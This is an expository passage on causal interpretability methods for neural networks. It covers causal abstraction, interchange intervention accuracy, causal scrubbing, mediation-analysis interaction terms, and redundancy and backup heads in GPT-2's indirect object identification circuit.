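The third step collapses a continuum of possible gaps into one binary variable, which records whether $x_1$ is larger. The output's mechanism becomes

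$$\text{out} = Y^* \cdot x_1 + (1 - Y^*) \cdot x_2$$

A person can follow an algorithm that finds out which number is larger and then returns it. This algorithm gives the right answer on every input.

The paper presents the result as a constructive abstraction, but the arithmetic supports this only for the first two steps. Suppose we run the network on (7, 4) and copy in $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the input (20, 5), where they are 15 and 0. The network returns $\frac{1}{2}(15 + 0 + 11) = 13$, but the algorithm still returns 7 because $Y^*$ is 1 on both inputs. If we instead copy the pair from (2, 9), where it is (0, 7), the network returns 9, while the algorithm with $Y^* = 0$ returns 4.

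The network adds half the gap to half the sum instead of selecting one of its inputs. Its output therefore depends on the size of the gap, which the binary variable doesn't record. The model after step 2 still contains the gap and correctly predicts 13 and 9. So the final model describes what the network computes but not how, and only interventions on $Y^*$ reveal the difference.

Merging a continuum into two values does work when later layers depend only on the distinction that remains. The same paper builds a network by hand for the task with four shapes, in which the algorithm compares two pairs. The network represents each shape by two numbers. It computes a distance $d_1$ between the first two shapes and a distance $d_2$ between the last two, and then

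$$|d_1 - d_2| - (1 - \varepsilon)(d_1 + d_2)$$

for a small $\varepsilon$. The result is positive only if exactly one of the distances is zero, which means that exactly one pair matches. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the paper's shapes, for instance, distances of 0 and 1.58 give about 0.16, while 1.30 and 1.62 give about −2.3. Replacing the 1.30 with 1.58 changes the number but not its sign, and the answer depends only on the sign. A yes-or-no variable can therefore stand in for each distance, even when both come from other inputs. The authors' code confirmed the equation for every permitted intervention.

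### Why single swaps are not enough

Suppose a network takes two numbers, $p$ and $q$, stores copies of them as $P$ and $Q$, and returns $P + Q$. It also receives the raw input through a separate route, and if both stored values differ from the raw input, it returns $p + q$ instead. The algorithm we want to test has the variables $P$ and $Q$ and returns their sum.

The base input is $p = 1$, $q = 2$. One source input has $P = 10$ and another has $Q = 20$.

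| Intervention | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| $P$ set to 10 | 12 | 12 |
| $Q$ set to 20 | 21 | 21 |
| $P$ set to 10 and $Q$ set to 20 | 3 | 30 |

When the experimenter swaps only one variable, the other stored value always matches the input, so the network never falls back on the raw input. The swap therefore succeeds for any base and source, and even exhaustive testing of one variable at a time would find no errors.

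Those tests do establish that a model with $P$ as its only intermediate variable, which returns $P + q$, is an exact abstraction of this network. So is the corresponding model with $Q$, which returns $p + Q$. But it is a mistake to combine them into a model that contains both variables, because neither set of tests shows what happens when both change.

The example is artificial, but the residual stream and backup components could make a transformer behave this way. Passing tests on pairs of variables doesn't guarantee passing tests on larger groups either. A network that falls back only when three stored values disagree with the input would pass every test that swaps one or two variables. The definition therefore requires the equation to hold for every combination of variables.

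### Scoring an imperfect match

A single mismatch is enough to rule out exact abstraction, and a trained network will rarely match an algorithm perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* therefore also defines approximate abstraction, which gives a score:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\text{Sim}\big(\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

The researcher has to choose a function $\text{Sim}$ that compares the two final states, a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over interventions, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$, such as the average.

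One of the paper's examples compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. For 12 and 23, both are 5. For 17 and 25, the last digit of the sum is 2, but the last digits add up to 12. The two values differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and are equal otherwise, so the average error is 4.5. A stricter measure, which the paper credits to Beckers and colleagues, is the largest error over all interventions, which is 10 here. If we tested only numbers that end in 4 or less, both measures would be zero.

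Experiments on neural networks mostly report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the special case where $\text{Sim}$ is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not, and the statistic is the average:

$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\text{out}(\mathcal{L}_i) = \text{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big]\Big]$$

IIA depends heavily on $\mathbb{P}$. Suppose $p$ and $q$ in the network with the fallback each range from 0 to 9, and we draw base and source inputs uniformly. When we swap both variables, both stored values differ from the base input 81% of the time. The network then returns the base total, which happens to be correct in about 6% of all joint swaps and is wrong in about 75%.

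| Interventions sampled | IIA |
|---|---|
| Single swaps only | 100% |
| Half single swaps, half joint swaps | 62% |
| Every possible combination, equally often | 26% |
| Joint swaps only | 25% |

All four figures describe the same network and the same alignment.

An IIA well above zero can also be weak evidence for an alignment. In the task with four shapes, suppose a researcher aligns the variable "the first two shapes match" with neurons that have no effect on the network's output. A random pair of shapes matches one time in three, so a random base and source have the same value for this variable with probability $\frac{1}{9} + \frac{4}{9} = \frac{5}{9}$. In those cases the swap doesn't change the algorithm's output either, so the useless alignment scores 56%. If the researcher picked only sources whose value differs from the base, the alignment would score zero. *Causal Abstraction* also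 notes that when the base and all the sources are the same input, IIA equals the network's accuracy on the task.

To interpret the score, a reader needs to know how the researchers chose their interventions, how many variables they changed at once and what the score would have been for an irrelevant set of neurons. Most experiments can test only a sample of the possible interventions, so the score also needs a confidence interval.

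### The relation that experiments test

Checking the full equation requires every function $\pi_X$, but nobody can write down what each possible activation vector in a trained network means. *Causal Abstraction* describes how interchange interventions avoid this problem. The researcher specifies only which neurons correspond to each variable and how the inputs and outputs correspond. Running the network and the algorithm on the same input then pairs each group's activations with a value of the matching variable. Activations that no input produces are not assigned a value.

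The resulting relation, which we can call input-restricted, is weaker than strong abstraction. In the network for the four shapes, the variable for the first pair corresponds to four neurons. There are nine possible pairs of shapes but only seven different activation vectors, because all three matching pairs give zeros. The alignment therefore assigns a meaning to only seven points in a four-dimensional space. Even from a perfect IIA, we can't infer what would happen if we set the neurons to their average activations, doubled their activations or added a vector to them.

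The alignment is also wrong if two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm gives the variable different values on them, because then no function $\pi_X$ can map the activations to the variable's values. For example, a group of neurons that stores only whether two shapes match cannot represent a variable that records which shape came first.

IIA is also weaker than the equation because it compares only outputs, while the equation requires every variable of the algorithm to end up with the right value. If a network always returns "yes", any algorithm that always returns "yes" will score 100%, whatever its intermediate variables are. In less extreme cases, an algorithm contains a variable that makes no difference to its output, and comparing outputs cannot show that this variable is missing from the network.

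Using several source inputs makes the test stricter while still using only interchange interventions. When the copied values form a new combination, however, later layers can compute activations that have no translation into the high-level model. The researcher can then compare the outputs but may be unable to check the states in between.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed another formal test called causal scrubbing. It also starts from a hypothesis that a small causal model corresponds to parts of the network, but it uses only swaps that should make no difference if that hypothesis is right.

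The experimenter takes a base input and works backwards from the output. For a part of the network that corresponds to a variable, they replace its input with another input that gives the variable the same value. For a part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the replacement can be any input. Each route through the network gets its own copy of the input, so a single run can mix many inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform as well on average as it did without the replacements.

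This method detects the fallback without changing $P$ or $Q$. Under the hypothesis, the output depends on the input only through those two variables, so the direct route from the raw input should not affect the output. The experimenter can feed (10, 20) into that route while $P$ and $Q$ stay at 1 and 2. Both stored values now disagree with the raw input, and the network returns 30 when it should return 3.

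Averaging can hide errors, however. Suppose the dataset for the binary model of the maximum network consists of the inputs (7, 4) and (20, 5). The variable $Y^*$ is 1 on both, so the experimenter may exchange the values of $y_1$ and $y_2$ between the two inputs. The outputs change from 7 and 20 to 13 and 14, but their average is still 13.5. A researcher who compares average outputs would accept the model, but measuring the average squared error or checking each output separately, as IIA does, would reveal the mistake.

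The two tests also differ when a hypothesis is overly detailed. Suppose each variable in the hypothesis stores the entire input. No other input gives those variables the same values as the base input, so causal scrubbing permits no real swaps and the hypothesis always passes. An interchange intervention can still copy a stored input from another run and check whether the network's output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstraction* shows that causal scrubbing can also be expressed in its framework, but a hypothesis that passes one test may still fail the other.

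## Why joint effects differ from the sum of single effects

Suppose noising one attention head lowers the logit difference by 2 and noising another lowers it by 3. Noising both in the same run may lower it by 5, but it may also lower it by 3, by 9 or not at all. The effect of changing one component usually depends on the state of the others, which researchers call interaction. Interaction affects even experiments that patch a single component.

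### What a single patch measures

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive what activation patching measures by rewriting it in the terms of mediation analysis. Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted input, $M$ a component and $Y$ the output score, such as the logit difference. Then $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the score on the clean input when $M$ has the value it takes on the corrupted one. Four runs matter, shown here with invented scores:

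| Run | Notation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $Y(a)$ | 5 |
| Corrupted | $Y(a')$ | −3 |
| Corrupted, with $M$ denoised | $Y(a', M(a))$ | 1 |
| Clean, with $M$ noised | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | 3 |

These scores define four effects:

- The total effect, $\text{TE} = Y(a) - Y(a')$, is the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs, here 8.
- The pure indirect effect, $\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, is what denoising $M$ restores, here 4.
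- The natural indirect effect, $\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, is what noising $M$ removes, here 2.
- The pure direct effect, $\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, is what changing the input achieves while $M$ stays at its corrupted value, here 6.

If $M$ made a fixed contribution to the score, noising would remove exactly what denoising restores. The gap between them is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

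Denoising therefore measures PIE, while noising measures PIE + INT. The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT, or 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 in the example. The interaction is negative because $M$ contributes 4 points when the rest of the network is corrupted, but only 2 when the rest is clean and can partly compensate for losing $M$.

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) defines it with the treatment held at its reference value, which is what denoising measures when the corrupted input is the reference. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and reserves "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment switched on, which noising measures. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the two quantities the "pure"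 and "total" natural indirect effects, respectively.

As Pearl defines them, the direct and indirect effects in the example are 6 and 4, which add up to 10, while the total effect is 8. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from clean back to corrupted. With $M$ held at its clean value, the reverse change takes the score from 5 to 1, so its direct effect is −4 and the total is 4 − (−4) = 8. The two ordinary effects add up to the total only when the direct effect of the reverse change is exactly the opposite of the forward one, as it is in a linear model.

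Interaction can account for the whole effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, PDE and PIE are both zero, yet the patient recovers when treated.

### Two components and a gate

Suppose components $A$ and $B$ are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and a gate outputs $A$ OR $B$, $A$ AND $B$, or $A + B$. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the last an ADDER gate. The effect of noising is how much the output falls, and the effect of denoising is how much it rises.

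| Gate | Method | $A$ alone | $B$ alone | Both | Joint effect minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Noising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | Noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | Noising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who noises one component at a time would conclude that the inputs to the OR gate do nothing and that the effects of the inputs to the AND gate add up to twice the total effect. Denoising one component at a time would lead to the same two errors with the gates swapped.

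The last column, for noising, is what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the cross-component interaction, or xINT. The single-component interaction, INT, instead compares $A$ with everything else in the network. When $A$ and $B$ are the only things that change, INT and xINT use the same four outputs with the signs reversed. For the OR gate, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, while xINT is +1. For the AND gate, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, while xINT is −1. Redundancy therefore gives a negative INT and a positive xINT, so a report of "negative interaction" is ambiguous unless it gives the formula. In a full network the two need not be opposites, because INT also includes $A$'s interactions with everything other than $B$.

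Chen and colleagues sort the connections in a circuit by comparing the results of noising and denoising. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. This works only if both searches are equally strict. If the noising search is looser, it will keep some weak ADDER connections that the denoising search drops, and these will be wrongly assigned to AND gates.

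The gates also explain why two careful studies can find different circuits for the same behaviour. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output needs every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every input of each OR and ADDER gate but only one input of each AND gate.

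The claim that any circuit is a combination of these three gates is too strong if a gate can only combine positive contributions. An exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, is a counterexample. It returns 0 on both the clean and the corrupted input, but noising either component alone raises the output to 1. Each single effect is therefore −1, while the joint effect is 0.

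### Larger sets

For a set $\mathcal{C}$ of components, write $Y(\mathcal{C})$ for the score on the clean input with every component in $\mathcal{C}$ noised, and $Y(\emptyset)$ for the unpatched clean score. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{M \in \mathcal{C}} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{C},\ |\mathcal{T}| \geq 2} \text{xINT}(\mathcal{T})$$

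$$\text{xINT}(\mathcal{T}) = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{T}} (-1)^{1 + |\mathcal{T} \setminus S|}\, Y(S)$$

This is the inclusion-exclusion principle from counting. Each xINT term is the effect a group of components adds beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups. For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two single effects. Replacing each NIE with PIE + INT separates out the part that denoising would measure.

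A set of $n$ components has $n$ single effects and $2^n - n - 1$ interactions. Ten components have 1,013 interactions, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Measuring every single effect and every pair can still miss a joint effect. In an OR gate with three inputs, all at 1, noising any one or two of them leaves the output at 1, so every single effect and pairwise interaction is zero, and the effect of noising all three comes entirely from the three-way interaction.

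The sum is much shorter when a researcher treats the components as just two groups, such as a proposed circuit and everything outside it. It then contains only two single effects and one interaction, which require four runs: one clean, two with one group noised, and one with both noised.

Cross-component interaction can occur in a model with no gate or other nonlinearity. The adding model with $S_2 = S_1 + z$ and output $S_2 + w$ returns 10 on its base input. Copying $S_1$ from the source (10, 20, 30, 40) raises the output by 27, and copying $S_2$ raises it by 54, but copying both also raises it by 54. The single effects add up to 81 because part of the change in $S_2$ comes from $S_1$, so the sum counts that part twice. INT is still zero for each variable, since every step is an addition. One component feeding another is therefore enough to produce xINT, although Vaidvanathan and colleagues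 attribute it to nonlinearities that the patched components share.

Noising and denoising also call for different sets of patches when the components form a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. In the corrupted run, it is enough to restore the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then sends the neuron the right signal. To preserve the behaviour in the clean run while noising everything else, an experimenter must leave those two paths and the path from the head to the neuron untouched.

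### The route around a component and the curvature bound

INT can be nonzero only if changing the input affects the output by some route that avoids the patched component. A transformer always has such a route, because each component only adds its output to the residual stream. The route around an attention head consists of the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. The route around an MLP layer is the residual stream.

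Later layers receive only the sum and apply nonlinear functions to it, so the effect of the head's contribution depends on the other contributions. In epidemiology, a variable that feeds both the path of interest and another path that bypasses it is called a "recanting witness", and it can make the effect along one path impossible to estimate from ordinary experiments. In a network, an experimenter can compute all four scores exactly, so the remaining question is how to divide the credit.

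Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show what limits the size of INT. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream, just after $M$ has written to it, into the output score. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the corresponding difference in everything that bypasses it. If $\Psi$ is smooth enough to have continuous second derivatives, then

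$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \leq \|\delta_M\|\, \|\delta_B\|\, \max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

The residual stream states from the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram $P$. The matrix $\nabla^2 \Psi$ contains the second derivatives of $\Psi$, which measure how sharply it curves, and $\bar{H}$ is the average of this matrix over $P$. INT is the effect of changing $M$ when the bypass is clean, minus its effect when the bypass is corrupted. The proof uses the fact that integrating the second derivative gives exactly this difference.

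Suppose the stream is a single number $z$ that starts at 0 and the score is $z^2$. On the clean input the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2, and on the corrupted input both add 0. The clean score is 9, denoising the component gives 1, noising it gives 4 and the corrupted score is 0, so INT = 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. Multiplying the two changes by the second derivative of $z^2$, which is 2 everywhere, gives the same value, 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If a more similar pair of prompts halves both changes, INT drops to 1, a quarter of its previous value.

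Interaction is therefore small when the two prompts produce similar activations or when the later layers are nearly affine over the relevant range. It is exactly zero if either $\delta_M$ or $\delta_B$ is zero, or if the effects of the two changes add up. That last condition is why interaction is mostly absent from networks that researchers compile from programs. The bound is an upper limit, so dissimilar prompts can still produce little interaction. The formula does not cover networks with ReLU functions because ReLU has a kink at zero, but INT still applies to them because it is defined using only the four scores.

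$\Psi$ includes the choice of output score, so that choice can create interaction. If two components each add 2 to the logit difference between the only two possible answers, their interaction measured in logits is zero. But if the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run, the probability of the right answer is 1.8% with neither component, 11.9% with one and 50% with both, so INT is +28 percentage points and the components resemble an AND gate. If the difference starts at 0 instead, the probabilities are 50%, 88.1% and 98.2%, so INT is −28 points and the same components resemble an OR gate.

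### Overdetermination, preemption and transitivity

Philosophers knew about the problem of the OR gate long before activation patching existed. On David Lewis's counterfactual theory, an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred given C and would not have occurred without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research relies on this theory without guarding against its known difficulties. In his standard example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so on Lewis's theory the shattering depends on neither.

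In preemption, one cause acts first and stops a second from having any effect. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, Billy's passes through empty air, but his would have broken it had she missed. Backup heads in language models behave in much the same way, becoming active when an experimenter disables the heads that normally perform the task. They usually make up only part of the loss, about 70% in a study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda. Suppose a head contributes 1 point to the score and its backup, otherwise inactive, can supply 0.7. Noising the head lowers the score by 0.3, noising the backup has no effect, and noising both lowers the score by 1, so xINT is 0.7.

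Mueller points out that preemption is easier to uncover than strict overdetermination. A researcher who has found the main head can disable it and check which other components now matter. Under strict overdetermination, the researcher has no such starting point because every component looks irrelevant by itself. But Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up at least partly, which makes each component detectable. Later measurements in GPT-2 small by Vaidvanathan and colleagues fit this picture of partial redundancy.

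Mueller argues that these puzzles about all-or-nothing causes apply to networks even though effects there come in degrees, because researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold, and so treat each component as either a cause or not. He also rejects the idea that missing a few components is harmless. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would be systematic.

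His other argument concerns transitivity. An output can depend on $B$, and $B$ on $A$, without the output depending on $A$. In a counterexample from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life, since the hiker would have survived without it.

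To apply the mediation formulas to this story, let $a$ be the situation with the boulder, $a'$ the one without it, $M$ ducking and $Y$ survival. The total effect of the boulder is 0. Its pure direct effect is −1, since a boulder kills a hiker who doesn't duck. Ducking doesn't affect survival when there is no boulder, so PIE is 0, but not ducking when there is one is fatal, so NIE is 1. The interaction is therefore +1, which cancels the direct effect. Ducking would appear essential under noising but would show no effect under denoising.

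Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee that dependence is transitive: $A$ must be able to produce every value of $B$, and every path from $A$ to the output must pass through $B$. Neurons and heads rarely meet either condition, because many others influence the same targets and create paths that bypass them. He suggests that the entire residual stream at the end of a layer could serve as the bottleneck. The stream meets the path condition if it includes every token position, but a single earlier component still cannot produce every possible state of the stream.

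A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the final output can therefore miss the steps that build an intermediate result. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. In a published circuit for this behaviour, a fourth-layer feature that promotes the next item had no inputs, so the circuit didn't show what activated it. Mueller repeated the search to explain that feature's activation instead of the model's answer. The new circuit ran from features that detect individual numbers, through features that detect sequences of numbers, to features that detect increasing sequences. The drawback is a much larger graph, because almost every component in a network has some local effect on another.

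### Removing interaction or reporting it

Denoising removes interaction from the estimate of a component's effect by measuring only PIE. But each input to an AND gate has a PIE of zero, so a ranking by PIE would drop components that the behaviour needs. Choosing more similar prompts reduces INT, but the patch then tests a narrower difference and may no longer involve the mechanism of interest. Merging $A$ and $B$ into a single unit gives an effect of 1 for both gates in either patching direction. However, the experimenter must know in advance which components belong together, and the merged unit can still interact with the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that only a search over combinations is guaranteed to control for interaction, but an exact search is infeasible for current models.

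They recommend reporting it instead, following *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which makes the same case for medicine. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, which is an interaction. High doses of radiation damage the reproductive organs and cause infertility even after the exposure has ended, which is pure mediation. Both exposures act through the damage they cause, but Ikram and VanderWeele treat the difference as clinical information rather than a statistical nuisance.

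A component with a large PIE can restore the behaviour even when everything around it is corrupted. A component with a PIE near zero and a large positive INT contributes only in combination with other components. Separating PIE from INT takes just one more patched run per component and prompt pair, since the clean and corrupted scores are already available, so reporting both is the better default. Mueller also advises researchers to patch in both directions, as do Heimersheim and Nanda.

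Even patching single components in both directions can miss a mechanism completely. Suppose three components are all 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Noising any one component leaves the other two at 1, so NIE is 0. Denoising any one leaves the other two at 0, so PIE is 0, and so is INT. These measures make all three components look irrelevant, but noising any two together changes the output from 1 to 0.

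## Experiments that patch groups of components in language models

The best-documented mechanism that single patches missed is in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* measured this with the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For corrupted inputs, which we can call ABC prompts, the study put three unrelated names into the same templates, so that no name appeared twice.

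### Twenty-six heads in seven groups

The study used path patching to work backwards from the output, first finding the attention heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. This identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, which the study sorted by where they attend and what they output. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
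| Duplicate Token | 3 | 0, 3 | Signal that a name has appeared before |
| Previous Token | 2 | 2, 4 | Copy each name to the next position, for the Induction heads |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | Turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the logit of the name they look at |
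| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 9–11 | Take over when the Name Movers are disabled |

Together, the heads are supposed to carry out a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that appears twice, and output the remaining name.

The researchers found the last group by accident. To check that they had found every Name Mover, they knocked out all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages over ABC prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than they expected. When they repeated the path patching with the Name Movers disabled, they found other heads writing the answer, and they kept the eight with the largest direct effect.

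### Faithfulness and completeness

The study then proposed three tests that later work on circuits adopted. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $F(M)$ the average for the whole model. A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The study's circuit had a gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing backup. If two identical sub-circuits feed an OR gate, either one alone reproduces the behaviour. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar under further damage, so that

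$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In the OR example, if $C$ contains one sub-circuit and $K$ removes it, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works. Minimality is the opposite check, that each head makes a difference after some set of other heads has been removed.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps. But when the researchers built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets built this way mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

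A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It would have seemed better than the larger one on faithfulness alone, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. Both circuits did equally badly under the greedy search. Both also relied on MLP layers that the study left intact, and the model could not do the task when every MLP layer after the first was knocked out.

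### Self-repair in other models

The study's tentative explanation for the backup heads was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so would favour networks with spare parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

One study used 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. It then measured how strongly every later layer pushed the logit of the model's top answer up or down. When an attention layer's output was replaced, a later attention layer often pushed the answer up more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally push it down, did so less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.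 That figure includes the change in the MLP layers, so backup heads alone account for less than 70%.

A near-zero ablation effect is thus ambiguous. Suppose component A adds 1 to a score. If a later component B always cancels whatever A wrote, the score is 0 with or without A. If B instead adds 1 only when A is missing, the score is 1 with or without A. Ablating A alone has no effect in either case, but ablating both components distinguishes the two cases, because the score stays at 0 in the first and falls from 1 to 0 in the second.

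Cancellation also happens in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers changed how much a layer added, the next layer adjusted its correction in response. Anyone who patches one layer of such a model should therefore expect the next layer to offset part of the change, even without any backup mechanism. GPT-2, which much of the circuit literature studies, was one of the two exceptions.

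### Knocking out the circuit and everything else

In 2026, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these interactions directly by repeating the IOI experiments on 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a clean sentence and an ABC prompt from the same template. They noised heads at every token position with activations from the ABC prompt, whereas the original study used averages. No single input produces the average activations, so they don't define the four runs that the interaction formulas need.

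| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The first two effects add up to 6.19, so the cross-component interaction between the two sets is about −2.5 (−2.52 before rounding). Noising every head did less damage than noising the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

This happens because noising the circuit reverses the effect of the other heads. While the circuit works, noising the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 points, so they favour the correct name. Once the circuit is noised, noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08 points, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. If the starting logit difference is roughly 3.5, as in the original study, noising the circuit takes it to about −1.2, a clear preference for "John". Noising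 everything brings it back to around zero, where the model has no preference.

The 1.44 is also the circuit's faithfulness gap, since faithfulness is measured by ablating everything outside the circuit. All the heads together account for 3.68 points. The circuit preserves 61% of that, but removing the circuit destroys 129% of it. The difference between the two percentages is the interaction between the circuit and the heads outside it. A faithfulness score measures the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit is intact, so it does not capture the opposite effect they have when the circuit is removed.

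The gap of 1.44 doesn't show that the original figure of 0.46 was a mistake. Besides using averages, the original study counted each head only at particular token positions. A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how the rest of the model is ablated, so it means little unless the ablation method is given.

### Heads that rank first in one direction and last in the other

The re-analysis also patched each head separately in both directions. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures PIE plus the head's interaction with the rest of the network. Below, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and ranks are out of 144.

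| Head | Group | PIE | Rank | Noising effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 |

L9H9 does more than any other head to restore the answer, but noising it lowers the score by only 0.294 points because the rest of the clean network makes up for most of the loss. The interaction for L9H9 is −2.281. Noising L9H6 improves the score, so a researcher who kept the heads with the largest positive noising effects would discard L9H6, even though it is the second-strongest Name Mover.

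Denoising misses most of the earlier heads. L8H6, for example, sends the Name Movers a signal about which position to avoid, but the signal has no useful effect in an ABC prompt, which contains neither "Mary" nor "John" to copy. All nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads are among the top 26 by noising effect, but only L5H5 is among the top 26 by PIE.

Patching heads in pairs and groups gives more detail about how they depend on each other. The cross-component interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of those nine earlier heads. This is consistent with the heads working in a chain, where disrupting one makes the other matter less.

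The eight backup heads are of two kinds. Some contribute more when the Name Movers are noised. The noising effect of L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once all three Name Movers are noised, and L11H2 switches from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Three others, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are noised, so they are extra contributors rather than replacements. The original procedure could not separate the two kinds because it selected heads by how much they wrote after the knockout, not by how much that amount had changed.

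Nanda's *Attribution Patching* distinguishes between parallel and serial redundancy. Parallel redundancy is fairly easy to reason about because each component keeps doing what it did before the patch. Serial redundancy is harder because the patch changes what the second component does.

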